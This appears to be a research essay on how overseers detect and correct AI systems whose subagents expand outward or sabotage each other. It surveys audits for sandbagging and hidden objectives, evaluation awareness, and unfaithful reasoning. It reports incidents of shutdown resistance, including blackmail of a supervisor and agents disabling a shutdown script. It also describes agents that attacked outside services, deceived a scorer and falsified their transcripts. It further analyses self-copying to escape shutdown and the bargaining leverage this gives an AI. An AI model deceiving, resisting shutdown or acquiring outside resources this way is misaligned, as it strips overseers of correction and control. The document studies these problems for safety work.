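| 1 in 10,000 runs | 99% | 97% | 74% |

To be 95% sure of seeing a failure at least once, overseers need about three times as many tests as the average number of runs between failures. The tests also have to resemble real use. If a subagent sabotages its rivals only when they handle large payments, thousands of tests without large payments won't reveal the sabotage.

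Overseers will see many failures in a widely used system that they missed in testing. An AI that does a million tasks a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000 will still fail 100 times a day. But recognising the failures as sabotage is harder. Suppose an AI already fails 10% of its tasks for ordinary reasons, and sabotage raises this to 11%. By a standard statistical calculation, overseers would need to run the sabotaged system and a clean one about 15,000 times each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would usually have no clean system for comparison, and error incoherence wouldn't help them much either.

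If the sabotage is consistent, the AI may seem less capable than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested how well investigators can detect this. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Investigators who only observed the models' behaviour failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it can also improve an honest model, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

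Sabotage between explicit subagents should be easier to find, because they have to send each other messages or change each other's files. In the July swarm, one agent asked the others to leave some shared work alone, then complained that someone had overwritten it. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. The message board preserved these conflicts, so people could read about them afterwards. Latent subagents in a single network may leave no such record.

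But even a good record takes a lot of reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Over six days, they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services to analyse the transcripts and the message board. They believe the transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but they still expect they missed some of the errors their AI assistants made.

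### Searching for hidden objectives

In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask others to find it. These audits are more relevant to latent subagents than ordinary tests are, because auditors try to learn what the model is pursuing as well as how often it fails.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known audit of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

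Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. One model and four teams are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but the result fits the other evidence that access matters.

Audits by AI agents would be cheaper but have been less successful. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent, which identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

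Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate varied questions, while tools for examining a model's internals helped only in some cases. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator, apparently because it used them poorly. Models were much easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on documents rather than on examples of the behaviour.

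These results seem to conflict on whether auditors need to look inside a model. The human experts in the earlier audit may have made better use of their access than the AI investigator did. They also had the training data, which overseers of a real system will usually have but outside auditors often won't.

Audits for rival subagents would be harder in at least one respect. The auditors in these studies had good reason to expect there was something to find, and could stop once they found it. With several subagents, finding one objective doesn't rule out others. If an audit had an independent 75% chance of finding each of three hidden objectives, it would find all three only 42% of the time. A real subagent's goal may also be vaguer than one that researchers planted, or appear only when that subagent is in control.

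### Can overseers trust tests and written reasoning?

All these methods become less reliable if the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 samples taken from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. By early 2026, this ability was interfering with safety testing. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that the testing organisation Apollo Research didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

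Evaluation awareness makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose a subagent sabotages its rivals in 1% of real runs, but in only 0.1% of runs that look like tests. The chance that 100 tests all miss the sabotage is then 90%, compared with 37% if the subagent behaved the same way in tests as in real runs. Evaluation awareness does less to hide expansion, because real acquisitions leave traces outside the test.

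However, recognising a test doesn't always improve an AI's behaviour. The agents in July knew they were in an evaluation, and many had read the paper that describes it. This made them behave worse, because they were trying to satisfy the scorer they imagined.

Overseers also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In the July attack, the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing of the agents' surroundings had increased during training. These signs were available before the attack, but OpenAI hadn't looked for them in this way.

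OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the automated reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is the company's own result, and it already knew which runs to examine. A reviewer that has to watch every run would raise false alarms, and overseers might start to ignore it.

Other experiments give less reason to trust written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models acknowledged using the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Records of actions aren't fully reliable either, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined.

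The hints were easy for the models to use without writing anything down. Planning a complicated attack probably requires more written reasoning, which could be why the July agents were so much more open. If so, written reasoning would be more useful for detecting expansion, which usually takes many steps, than for detecting a subagent that slightly distorts a forecast. In a composite AI, a latent subagent might also affect what the AI does without controlling what it writes, so overseers might not be reading that subagent's reasoning.

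### Rival subagents as informants

Internal rivalry could help overseers if a subagent told them what the others were doing. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests only that a human-aligned subagent might gain influence from being able to do this. In the bargaining example, suppose A threatens to alert the overseers, who would then retrain the system and cut B's fallback from 3 to 1. If B gives way, A's share rises from 5 to 6 and A has no reason to alert anyone, so the overseers learn nothing. They still benefit if A uses its extra influence on their behalf.

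The July attack provides some evidence about how often agents inform on each other. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent did so. If the agents had acted independently, this would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 400 would raise the alarm under those conditions. But they were reading each other's messages, so the estimate is less certain than that calculation implies.

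Some agents objected to what the others were doing. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. The agents could restrain each other, but they raised their concerns on the message board rather than with their overseers. Those who considered telling a human mostly decided that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

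This isn't a fair test of Ngo's suggestion, because the agents had little to gain from exposing each other, most were copies of the same model, and OpenAI hadn't given them an obvious way to report problems. But it does show that overseers can't expect informants to appear just because a system has many parts.

Developers could try to create an informant deliberately. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with a report on whether it had broken any instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting to a bad answer did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is promising, but the same network produces both the answer and the report, and the report can reveal only what the part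 of the network that writes it can access.

Competition law offers an example of how to reward informants. Members of a price-fixing cartel have good evidence against each other but usually keep quiet. In 1993, the US Department of Justice guaranteed immunity to the first company in each cartel that confessed before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A subagent might similarly inform on its rivals if overseers promised that it would keep its influence. But it would have to believe them, and overseers might not be able to keep that promise to a latent subagent, since retraining the network might change the informant too.

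Rewards for informing would also encourage false accusations, which are an easy form of internal sabotage. Suppose that one subagent in ten is dangerous, and a rival would accuse 90% of the dangerous subagents and 30% of the harmless ones. An accused subagent would then have only a 25% chance of being dangerous. Accusations would be more useful if they included evidence that overseers could check for themselves, such as a hidden account or an altered file. Such evidence is easier to provide when the accused subagent has been expanding than when it has been withholding what it knows.

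Overseers already depend on AI models to report on other AIs, because no human can read millions of pages of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July attack, even though copies of that model had taken part. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

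## Which case is easier for overseers to correct?

Outward expansion is probably easier to correct than internal sabotage at first, but harder later. While an AI depends on its overseers' computers, they can stop its expansion by switching it off, but they may lose this ability once the AI has resources they don't control. Internal sabotage rarely prevents overseers from switching the AI off, but it makes the AI harder to repair. Overseers who want to keep using it may retrain the wrong subagent, or retrain the right one and strengthen another.

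*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which also requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Outward expansion mainly threatens that capacity, so overseers may know what is wrong but be unable to fix it. Internal sabotage mainly threatens sensing, so overseers may have enough power to intervene but use it on the wrong part of the system. The paper also argues that an AI can cause people to lose control through disruption, even if it gains no control itself.

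### Why an AI might resist correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

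An AI that coherently pursues a goal can have reason to violate all of these conditions. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and cares only about how many orders it ships. It will ship none if its overseers shut it down, and perhaps fewer if they retrain it to care about worker safety too. It judges both changes by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent them. The easiest way might be to mislead the overseers or leave a broken off switch unrepaired.

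Most of the research focuses on shutdown, the simplest correction. *Human Control* (2023) gives a practical reason: an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to show that an AI can also have a reason to accept shutdown. In the game, the AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to allow it. The AI wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The table below shows the AI's expected payoff from each choice.

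| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Lets a reliable human decide | Lets a human decide who misjudges one case in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If the human always judges correctly, the AI never does worse by letting them decide, and it does better whenever it has any doubt. But if the human misjudges one case in five, an AI that is 95% confident does better by acting at once, even though it wants only what is good for the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a related problem in which the AI and the human each have information the other lacks, which can give even a helpful AI an incentive to avoid shutdown. The payoffs in such a game may leave out some of what the human cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs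 could still do harm.

An AI with a goal of its own has much less reason to wait. If the action is worth 10 to it whether or not the human likes it, and it expects the human to allow the action 60% of the time, waiting is worth only 6. It would therefore give up as much as 4 to get around the human.

How easily overseers can correct a composite AI depends a lot on how many of its subagents it takes to resist. Suppose each of five subagents independently has a 90% chance of preferring to accept a shutdown. The chance of resistance is 41% if any one of them can resist alone, but only 0.001% if all five have to agree to resist. Making shutdown the default and requiring unanimity to prevent it would therefore be a strong protection, as long as the subagents couldn't get around the rule. It would be weaker for subagents in the same network, whose preferences are probably correlated.

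### How likely is resistance?

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result about agents that can affect whether somebody presses their shutdown button. It applies to an agent that has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and doesn't mind tampering with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

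Thorstad doubts that a general preference to keep running makes catastrophe likely. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on might be dangerous. This helps only if the AI cares what people want, but Thorstad argues that those who expect a catastrophe have to show that AIs will care too little to heed an emphatic warning. In a composite AI, some subagents might care enough to stop and others might not, so the AI's response would depend on which of them control it.

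In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. In a situation unlike anything in training, the AI can either shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to. If one set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of these two states makes shutdown a worse choice, provided the AI gives later rewards enough weight. The more such states there are, the less likely the AI is to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets of rewards are equally likely, because AI models generalise from their training, just as someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one.

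Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails that revealed a supervisor's affair and his plan to shut the model down. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

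An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether if the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown or why people wanted it. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their assigned task. The maths problems also involved no serious harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about an AI that has already begun to expand.

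### When expansion becomes irreversible

Overseers can stop an expansion fairly easily while the AI still runs on their own machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI could have ended the runs if it had understood what was happening. Stopping an AI would be harder if it could run elsewhere. If it has copied itself to ten outside servers, and overseers have a 90% chance of finding and shutting down each copy, they will shut down all ten only 35% of the time. With 20 copies, the chance falls to 12%, and if a surviving copy can make more, they have to start again.

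Outside resources would also help the AI if its overseers tried to negotiate with it. Suppose the two sides have 10 units of value to divide. Without a deal, the overseers could secure 6, and the AI would get nothing if they switched it off. If they split the remaining 4 evenly, the AI gets 2. If the AI acquires outside servers worth 3 to it, only 1 unit remains to split, and it gets 3.5. If its outside resources are worth 5, the two sides could get 11 in total without a deal, so no division of the 10 units would leave both better off.

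Overseers can also weaken their own position. If they let an AI run a power grid and lay off the people who knew how to run it, their fallback might drop from 6 to 2. The AI's share would then rise from 2 to 4, even if it had no outside servers. The overseers could still switch the AI off, but doing so might black out a city.

A single coherent AI is easier for overseers in one respect, because they have only one set of goals to diagnose and one party to bargain with. If they know what the AI wants, they can predict which corrections it will resist, and a deal with it covers the whole system. For example, they might let an AI that wants to finish a research project do so under supervision if it gives up its outside servers. A coalition that agrees only on expansion is harder to satisfy, since a deal that suits one subagent may not suit another. But having a single party to bargain with helps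 mainly while the AI has a poor fallback if it refuses a deal. Once its fallback is good, overseers may know exactly what it wants and still be unable to offer enough for it to accept.

### Repairing the wrong subagent

Internal sabotage can lead overseers to blame the wrong subagent. Suppose an AI relies on subagent A for its forecasts, and subagent B secretly feeds A bad data. Overseers see the bad forecasts and retrain the AI to rely on B instead. B no longer has a rival to undermine, so it stops interfering and the forecasts improve. The overseers conclude that they have fixed the problem, but the AI now relies on the subagent that caused it.

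The forecasts would also have improved if the overseers had correctly blamed B. If they identify the right subagent 60% of the time and the AI's work improves whether or not they are right, the improvement gives them no reason to be more than 60% confident. They could learn more by giving A data they had checked themselves and seeing whether its forecasts were still bad. This is straightforward if A is an explicit subagent, but overseers may have no way to run a latent subagent on its own.

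Removing the right subagent also shifts influence to the others. Suppose three subagents have 50%, 30% and 20% of the influence over an AI, and overseers remove the first. If the other two keep their relative strength, they now have 60% and 40%. Either might use its new influence to sabotage the other, and overseers would have to diagnose the system again. If each diagnosis relies on reports from rival subagents, overseers could keep removing whichever subagent is worst at shifting blame.

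Overseers can't correct an AI whose subagents sabotage each other simply by changing its goal, because no single goal explains its behaviour. But if they know when the sabotage began and saved an earlier version, they can restore that version. This works even if they never find out which subagent was responsible, though they lose whatever the AI has learned since, and the same training might produce the same rivalry again. Restoring an old version isn't enough for an AI that has expanded, because any copies it had made elsewhere would remain.

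### What logarithmic pooling implies about retraining

Lee and colleagues' theory explains more precisely how retraining could strengthen the wrong subagent. It combines the subagents' probability distributions by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the weighted distributions together. The weights add up to one, so a subagent can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose there are only two outcomes: the AI accepts a shutdown or continues. Subagent A puts 90% on accepting, which is odds of 9 to 1, and B puts 60% on it, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If their weights are equal, the composite's odds are the square root of 9 × 1.5, or about 3.7 to 1, so it puts 79% on accepting. If subagent i puts a probability of xᵢ on accepting and the composite puts x on it, the subagent's gain from belonging to the composite is:

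Gain = (x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The second factor is positive if the subagent favours accepting and negative if it favours continuing. A subagent therefore gains only if the composite leans further towards the subagent's preferred outcome than the subagent does. Here, A loses 0.25 and B gains 0.08.

Two subagents with different probabilities can never both gain, because the composite's probability always lies between theirs. If they favour the same outcome, the one more committed to it loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, because the composite gives each one's favourite a lower probability than that subagent does. For example, if A assigns an outcome 80% and B assigns it 30%, the composite assigns it 57%, so A loses 0.32 and B loses 0.23.

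Adding a third outcome can change this, as in the earlier example where both subagents put 70% on a compromise. Overseers might therefore meet less resistance from a divided AI if they could offer something between shutting it down and letting it continue, such as a pause with a promise to keep a copy. This is only suggestive, because the model measures gains solely by these logarithmic scores.

Lee and colleagues also use the model to explain why training an AI to be helpful might make hostile behaviour easier to bring out, an effect some users of language models have reported. They call the good persona Luigi and its antagonist Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. Suppose Luigi puts 80% on friendly behaviour and 20% on hostile behaviour, Waluigi does the reverse, and a neutral persona puts 50% on each. The composite's behaviour then depends only on the difference between Luigi's weight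 and Waluigi's.

| | Luigi's weight | Neutral weight | Waluigi's weight | Chance of friendly behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 57% |
| Luigi gains weight, behaviour can change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Luigi gains weight, behaviour has to stay the same | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 57% |

Developers often limit how far a round of training can change a model's overall behaviour, so that it keeps its other abilities. Lee and colleagues prove that Waluigi has to gain weight when Luigi does if this limit is smaller than the change that strengthening Luigi would cause by itself. The proof assumes that no other friendly persona loses weight, since that loss could offset Luigi's gain instead. Developers whose training visibly makes a model friendlier may therefore be closer to the second row, where Waluigi's weight doesn't change.

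The other result concerns how to suppress Waluigi. In the model, training can change behaviour only by adjusting the weights of the available personas, and none of these may correspond closely to the harmful behaviour. If developers first train the model to display a Waluigi persona, they get a more direct control, which they can then turn down. For a small allowed change of size ε, the most they can reduce the probability of harmful outcomes is roughly ε × L, where L measures how well the available personas separate harmful outcomes from harmless ones. A new persona that contributes d raises L:

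L_new² = L_old² + d²

Suppose harmful outcomes have a probability of 20%, ε is 0.1, L_old is 0.24 and d is 0.32, which makes L_new 0.4. Using only the existing personas, including by reinforcing Luigi, developers can reduce the probability to 17.6% at best. If they elicit Waluigi and then suppress it, they can reduce the probability to 16%.

This result is a theorem, not an experimental finding, and Lee and colleagues claim only that suppression can be more effective in theory in their summary for lay readers. The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, small changes, and a new persona that is relevant to the harmful outcomes and can't be reproduced by the existing personas.

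The comparison also seems to favour eliciting and suppressing Waluigi, because the limit ε applies to the suppression but not to the training that brings Waluigi out. A model can be divided into subagents in many ways, and whether Waluigi counts as new depends on the division. Real training can also do more than adjust the weights of existing personas, so the method's advantage could be much smaller in practice. If the subagent is situationally aware, the method could be dangerous, because a saboteur could use its period of control to influence later training.

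### A shutdown design with two subagents

Some researchers have tried to make an AI easier to correct by dividing it on purpose. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell design an AI with one subagent that wants to do the AI's task and another that wants the AI to shut down. The AI acts, somebody presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the AI acts again. Both subagents have to agree on each action, or the AI takes a default action.

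The task subagent plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, whatever anyone does, and the shutdown subagent plans as if somebody will. Each can therefore promise the other full control in the case it treats as impossible, so the AI does what the shutdown subagent wants if somebody presses the button and what the task subagent wants otherwise. Until they agree to this, each subagent vetoes anything that would leave it worse off than the default action, so the task subagent can't build a successor that refuses to shut down. Neither subagent has a reason to try to influence the button, because neither expects to be able to.

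*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) considers the same two subagents without these special assumptions about the button. The AI then maximises the product of their payoffs. Suppose the product is 0.9 if the button isn't pressed and 0.5 if it is, and both are equally likely, so the average is 0.7. If the AI can cut the chance of a press to 10% by doing something that lowers the product by 0.1 in either case, the average rises to 0.76, so it tampers with the button. If the product were higher with a press than without one, the AI would try to get itself shut down instead, and it would have neither incentive only if the two values were exactly equal.

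Wentworth replied that the main omission was the assumptions about the button. Under those assumptions, a task subagent that is certain nobody will press the button would expect only the loss of 0.1.

But an AI that plans with false assumptions can make bad decisions. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the AI would lose money to anyone who knew better by betting that the button's state had nothing to do with whether a human pressed it. A reply suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs that would only trade on the AI's internal betting market, but did not settle whether this would bring the tampering back.

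Another commenter worried that the shutdown subagent would veto every long-term investment because it expects a shutdown before the investment pays off. The reply was that this depends on how costs and benefits count toward the subagent's goal, which the proposal leaves open. Choosing a default action is difficult for a similar reason. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may veto everything else.

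The shutdown subagent also doesn't protect the button. It would expect a press even if somebody had removed the button, so it has no reason to veto the removal. Wentworth and Lorell hope the task subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects nobody to press, but this wouldn't stop the AI from destroying the button by accident.

The design would be hard to extend to other instructions, because it needs a subagent with a veto for each instruction overseers might give. If 100 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing an action, at least one would veto it 63% of the time. The problem may be smaller for shutdown at different times, because subagents that expect the shutdown button to be pressed at nearly the same time have nearly the same preferences.

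The design is also vulnerable to internal sabotage. A commenter noted that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other before the shutdown button is pressed, to remove its veto, and that the balance might fail if one became much smarter than the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents negotiate instead of breaking out. The proposal could therefore make an AI easier to shut down only if overseers had already found a way to stop its subagents from attacking each other.

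### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the problem in his theorem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he argues against relying on AIs that always do what people want, because nobody has found a dependable way to build them and success would be hard to verify. He would instead train AIs to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an AI prefers five coins to four if it runs for an hour in both cases, but it has no preference between four coins in one hour and ten coins in two hours.

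Having no preference between a longer and a shorter run is different from being indifferent. An indifferent AI would choose the longer run if it came with an extra coin, whereas an AI without a preference would still have none, so the benefits of running longer don't give it a reason to resist shutdown. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the committees in *Why Subagents?*. One can picture it as a committee of two in which one member favours a longer run, the other a shorter one, and each has a veto.

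*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. In its model, a human sends an AI preferences and a shutdown instruction, and the AI can block or cause the shutdown.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's idea on simple agents. The agents move around a small grid, collect coins, and can step on a button that extends the game. Training rewards them for varying how long they play. The researchers scored the agents for neutrality, which is highest when every game length is equally likely. They also scored them for usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

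Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large loss. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the extended game 100. A neutral agent extends the game half the time and averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent always extends it and gets 100, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss arises only where the AI can affect how long it runs, so it seems acceptable if overseers normally decide that. An AI that needed to protect itself from accidents would lose more.

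*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes trammelling, a way an AI with incomplete preferences could still tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be in a rich or a poor environment, and in each there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button, which makes its run short. A long run yields 10 coins in the rich environment and 4 in the poor one, and a short run yields 3 in both. If the AI prevents the press in the rich environment and causes it in the poor one, its overall chance of a short run is still 50%, but its long runs now yield 10 coins on average instead of 7, so it can gain from tampering without any preference between long and short runs.

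Whether an AI would do this depends on the rule it uses to turn preferences into choices. Sami Petersen has proposed a rule that might prevent it, but the essay leaves open whether the rule works. If we picture the AI as a committee, trammelling is a contract like the one over the pizza. The member that favours short runs gives up its veto in the rich environment in exchange for the other giving up its veto in the poor one. The design therefore protects the off switch only if the members can't make such deals or have no reason to.

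## Can one case turn into the other?

If overseers stop an AI's subagents from sabotaging each other, the subagents may expand outward instead, and blocking expansion may lead them back to sabotage. Economists have built models in which both switches happen. Whether an AI's subagents would switch depends on what they compete over, whether they can act jointly, and whether they all stand to lose from oversight. Expansion and sabotage can also occur together, and the internal contest can end with one subagent in control of everything.

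### How conflict flips from inside to outside

In Münster's earlier model, members of a group always fight each other and outsiders at the same time, and they shift gradually from one fight to the other as conditions change. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2005) changes one assumption, and the shift becomes much more abrupt.

The assumption concerns how effort turns into shares. In the earlier model, a member's share depends on the ratio of its effort to everyone else's. If nobody else fights, the tiniest effort wins everything, so some fighting always pays. In the newer model, the share depends on the difference in effort:

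share of member i = exp(a·xᵢ) / (exp(a·x₁) + … + exp(a·xₘ))

As before, xᵢ is the time member i spends on internal conflict, m is the size of its group, and a and b measure how decisive internal and external conflict are. A member that doesn't fight still keeps something. If everyone fights equally hard, a small increase in xᵢ raises member i's share at a relative rate of a(m − 1)/m, however much they already fight. The rate for fighting other groups is b(G − 1)/G, where G is the number of groups.

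Neither rate falls as fighting increases, so members put all their fighting time into whichever conflict has the higher rate. They don't fight full time because production becomes more worthwhile as less of it gets done. The table below shows the results for two groups of four if output is proportional to productive time.

| a | b | Internal conflict | External conflict | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
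| 1 | 1 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose one of the groups is a composite AI. Reducing a from 1 to 0.7 makes sabotage a little less common. A further small reduction, to 0.6, ends it, but the subagents then spend three quarters of their time fighting outsiders. If overseers respond by making expansion half as rewarding, the sabotage returns. The subagents work full time only in the last row, where neither kind of conflict benefits them.

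Both kinds of conflict occur together only if the two rates are exactly equal. Münster and Staal suggest that this could help explain the civil wars that followed the Cold War, because the two blocs had less to gain from confronting each other, so conflict broke out inside one of them.

It isn't clear which contest model better describes an AI. A latent subagent whose influence comes from the network's weights probably keeps some of that influence without competing, which is closer to the newer model. When there is only one assignment, an explicit subagent may get nothing unless it competes, which is closer to the older model. If the older model fits better, overseers would see a gradual shift from sabotage to expansion and have more time to react.

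### When the members decide together

So far, each member has made all its own choices in a single step. In the published version of their paper, Münster and Staal (2011) mainly study groups that first decide jointly how much time each member must spend on external conflict. Each member then chooses how to divide its remaining time between infighting and production.

In the first row of the table, members spend 83% of their time on infighting. If one group makes each member spend a quarter of its time fighting outsiders, the members take that time from infighting, and total production doesn't fall. Production is already so low that they would lose more by cutting it further than they could win from each other. If the other group does nothing, the first group's share of the output rises from 50% to 73%.

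The other group has the same incentive. In equilibrium, both groups put 83% of their time into external conflict and none into infighting. They still spend 17% on production, so each member ends up with exactly as much as it had when all the fighting was internal.

Under these conditions, the amount of external conflict depends on a, not b. Cutting b from 1 to 0.1 would still leave external conflict at 83%. Overseers could therefore make outside resources much harder to seize without reducing the AI's attempts to seize them. And the more the subagents could gain by sabotaging each other, the more they would fight outsiders to avoid that sabotage.

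The members may not need to decide jointly. If each chooses its own external effort before the infighting starts, the outcome can be the same unless fighting takes up more than about 80% of everyone's time. A member that holds back external effort ends up doing more of the production without getting a larger share of the output. But if infighting is tempting enough and the group can't force its members to contribute, they go back to fighting each other.

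An AI might therefore switch from sabotage to expansion without any change in its subagents' goals. Developers might cause the switch just by giving the AI a shared memory or a planning step that lets subagents commit themselves before they compete.

### A common enemy that takes most of the prize

Outsiders can also reduce infighting without provoking much resistance. *Inside versus outside ownership* (Müller and Wärneryd, 2001) compares a firm owned by its managers with one owned by outsiders. The managers can't write complete contracts, so they fight over the profits, for instance by charging private expenses to the firm. Outside owners also have to fight the managers for their share, because the managers control the accounts.

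With four managers and no outside owner, fighting among the managers uses up 75% of the profits. With a single outside owner, the owner captures 94% of the profits, and the total loss from the managers' infighting and their conflict with the owner falls to about 10%. The managers fight less among themselves because there is little left to fight over. They also put up little resistance to the owner, since each manager hopes the others will resist and expects to lose much of any gain to infighting. They agree to the arrangement because the owner pays them for the firm in advance.

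The managers don't unite against the outside owner, whom Müller and Wärneryd call a "common enemy". The same equations imply that the managers would keep 20% of the profits instead of 6% if they either ended their infighting or resisted the owner jointly, and half if they did both. This supports the worry that ending internal conflict would make an AI's subagents more effective against their overseers.

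Unity among the overseers also matters. When 16 outside owners share their gains equally but act separately, each leaves the work to the others. The managers then keep half the profits even while fighting each other, and the total loss rises to 41%. A composite AI might likewise keep much more influence if it answers to many uncoordinated overseers rather than to one.

In this model, infighting falls because there is less to win. Overseers could similarly try leaving subagents less to compete over, for instance by fixing each one's computing time in advance. This should reduce the incentive for sabotage without giving the subagents more capacity to expand.

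### Would pressure unite an AI's subagents?

If outside pressure makes subagents stop fighting each other, stricter oversight could produce a more united AI. For this to happen, several things would have to be true:

- Oversight threatens most of the subagents, so that few of them gain by siding with the overseers.
- The subagents recognise the threat, can agree on a response, and can hold each other to it.
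- What they use against each other, such as computing time or skill at deception, also works against overseers.

For the end of infighting to free capacity for expansion, their resources would also have to be limited, as in Münster's main model.

Overseers have some control over the first condition. In the bargaining example, two subagents divide 10 units and get 5 each. If retraining reduces the total to 8, each gets 4, so both have a reason to resist. If retraining cuts only A's fallback, from 3 to 1, B's share rises to 6, so B has a reason to help. Targeted corrections are therefore less likely than general ones to unite the subagents, but overseers must identify the right target.

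The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 aren't a good test, because they had few conflicts to set aside. Most of the relevant evidence is about people. *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein, 1976) reviewed research from several social sciences and found that external conflict doesn't always make groups more cohesive, and that the effect depends on other variables.

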